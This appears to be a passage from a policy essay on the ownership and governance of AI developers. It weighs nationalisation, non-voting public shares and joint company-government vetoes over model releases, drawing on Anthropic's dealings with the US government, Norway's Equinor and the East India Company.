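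Whoever controlled a state-owned AI developer would control what answers hundreds of millions of people get from its model and whom the police could use it to watch. Anthropic was able to refuse to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans because it was independent of the government. If the government had owned Anthropic, the company could not have refused, though individual engineers could have resigned.

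This objection is strong against nationalisation, but much weaker against a public fund that holds shares without votes. Private ownership also protects people less than it seems. The American government made Anthropic withdraw two models without owning any of the company. Kris describes how the government has also taken revenue shares, fees and equity stakes in important companies. A statute that set out the government's rights as an owner might restrain officials more than the present mixture of private deals and threats.

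Separating the government's roles as owner and regulator would help. Norway owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but a separate agency regulates safety on its offshore platforms. That arrangement handles the conflict between profit and safety fairly well. It wouldn't stop a government from using a publicly owned AI developer for surveillance or propaganda, so the developer would also need legal limits on what any agency could ask its models to do.

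Amodei has said that he is uncomfortable with private companies building AI, but he prefers some form of joint governance to control by the government alone (Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*). He has an interest in joint governance because it would let his company keep part of its power. It still has an advantage, because a company and a government that each hold a veto can check each other.

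From 1784 to 1858, the East India Company's directors and the British government's Board of Control shared power over British India. Critics complained that each could blame the other when things went wrong. John Stuart Mill, who drafted the Company's petition against the Crown's takeover, argued that a body outside party politics governed India better than ministers would. As a Company employee, Mill had a stake in the question, and many Indians had reason to think that both the Company and ministers governed badly.

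Joint governance of AI would therefore have to specify who decides what. Either side should be able to block a dangerous release, and should have to publish its reasons. These vetoes would delay some useful models and would fail if both sides wanted the release, as they might if the government owned shares or feared that China was about to take the lead. A court or an independent regulator would still need the power to stop them both.
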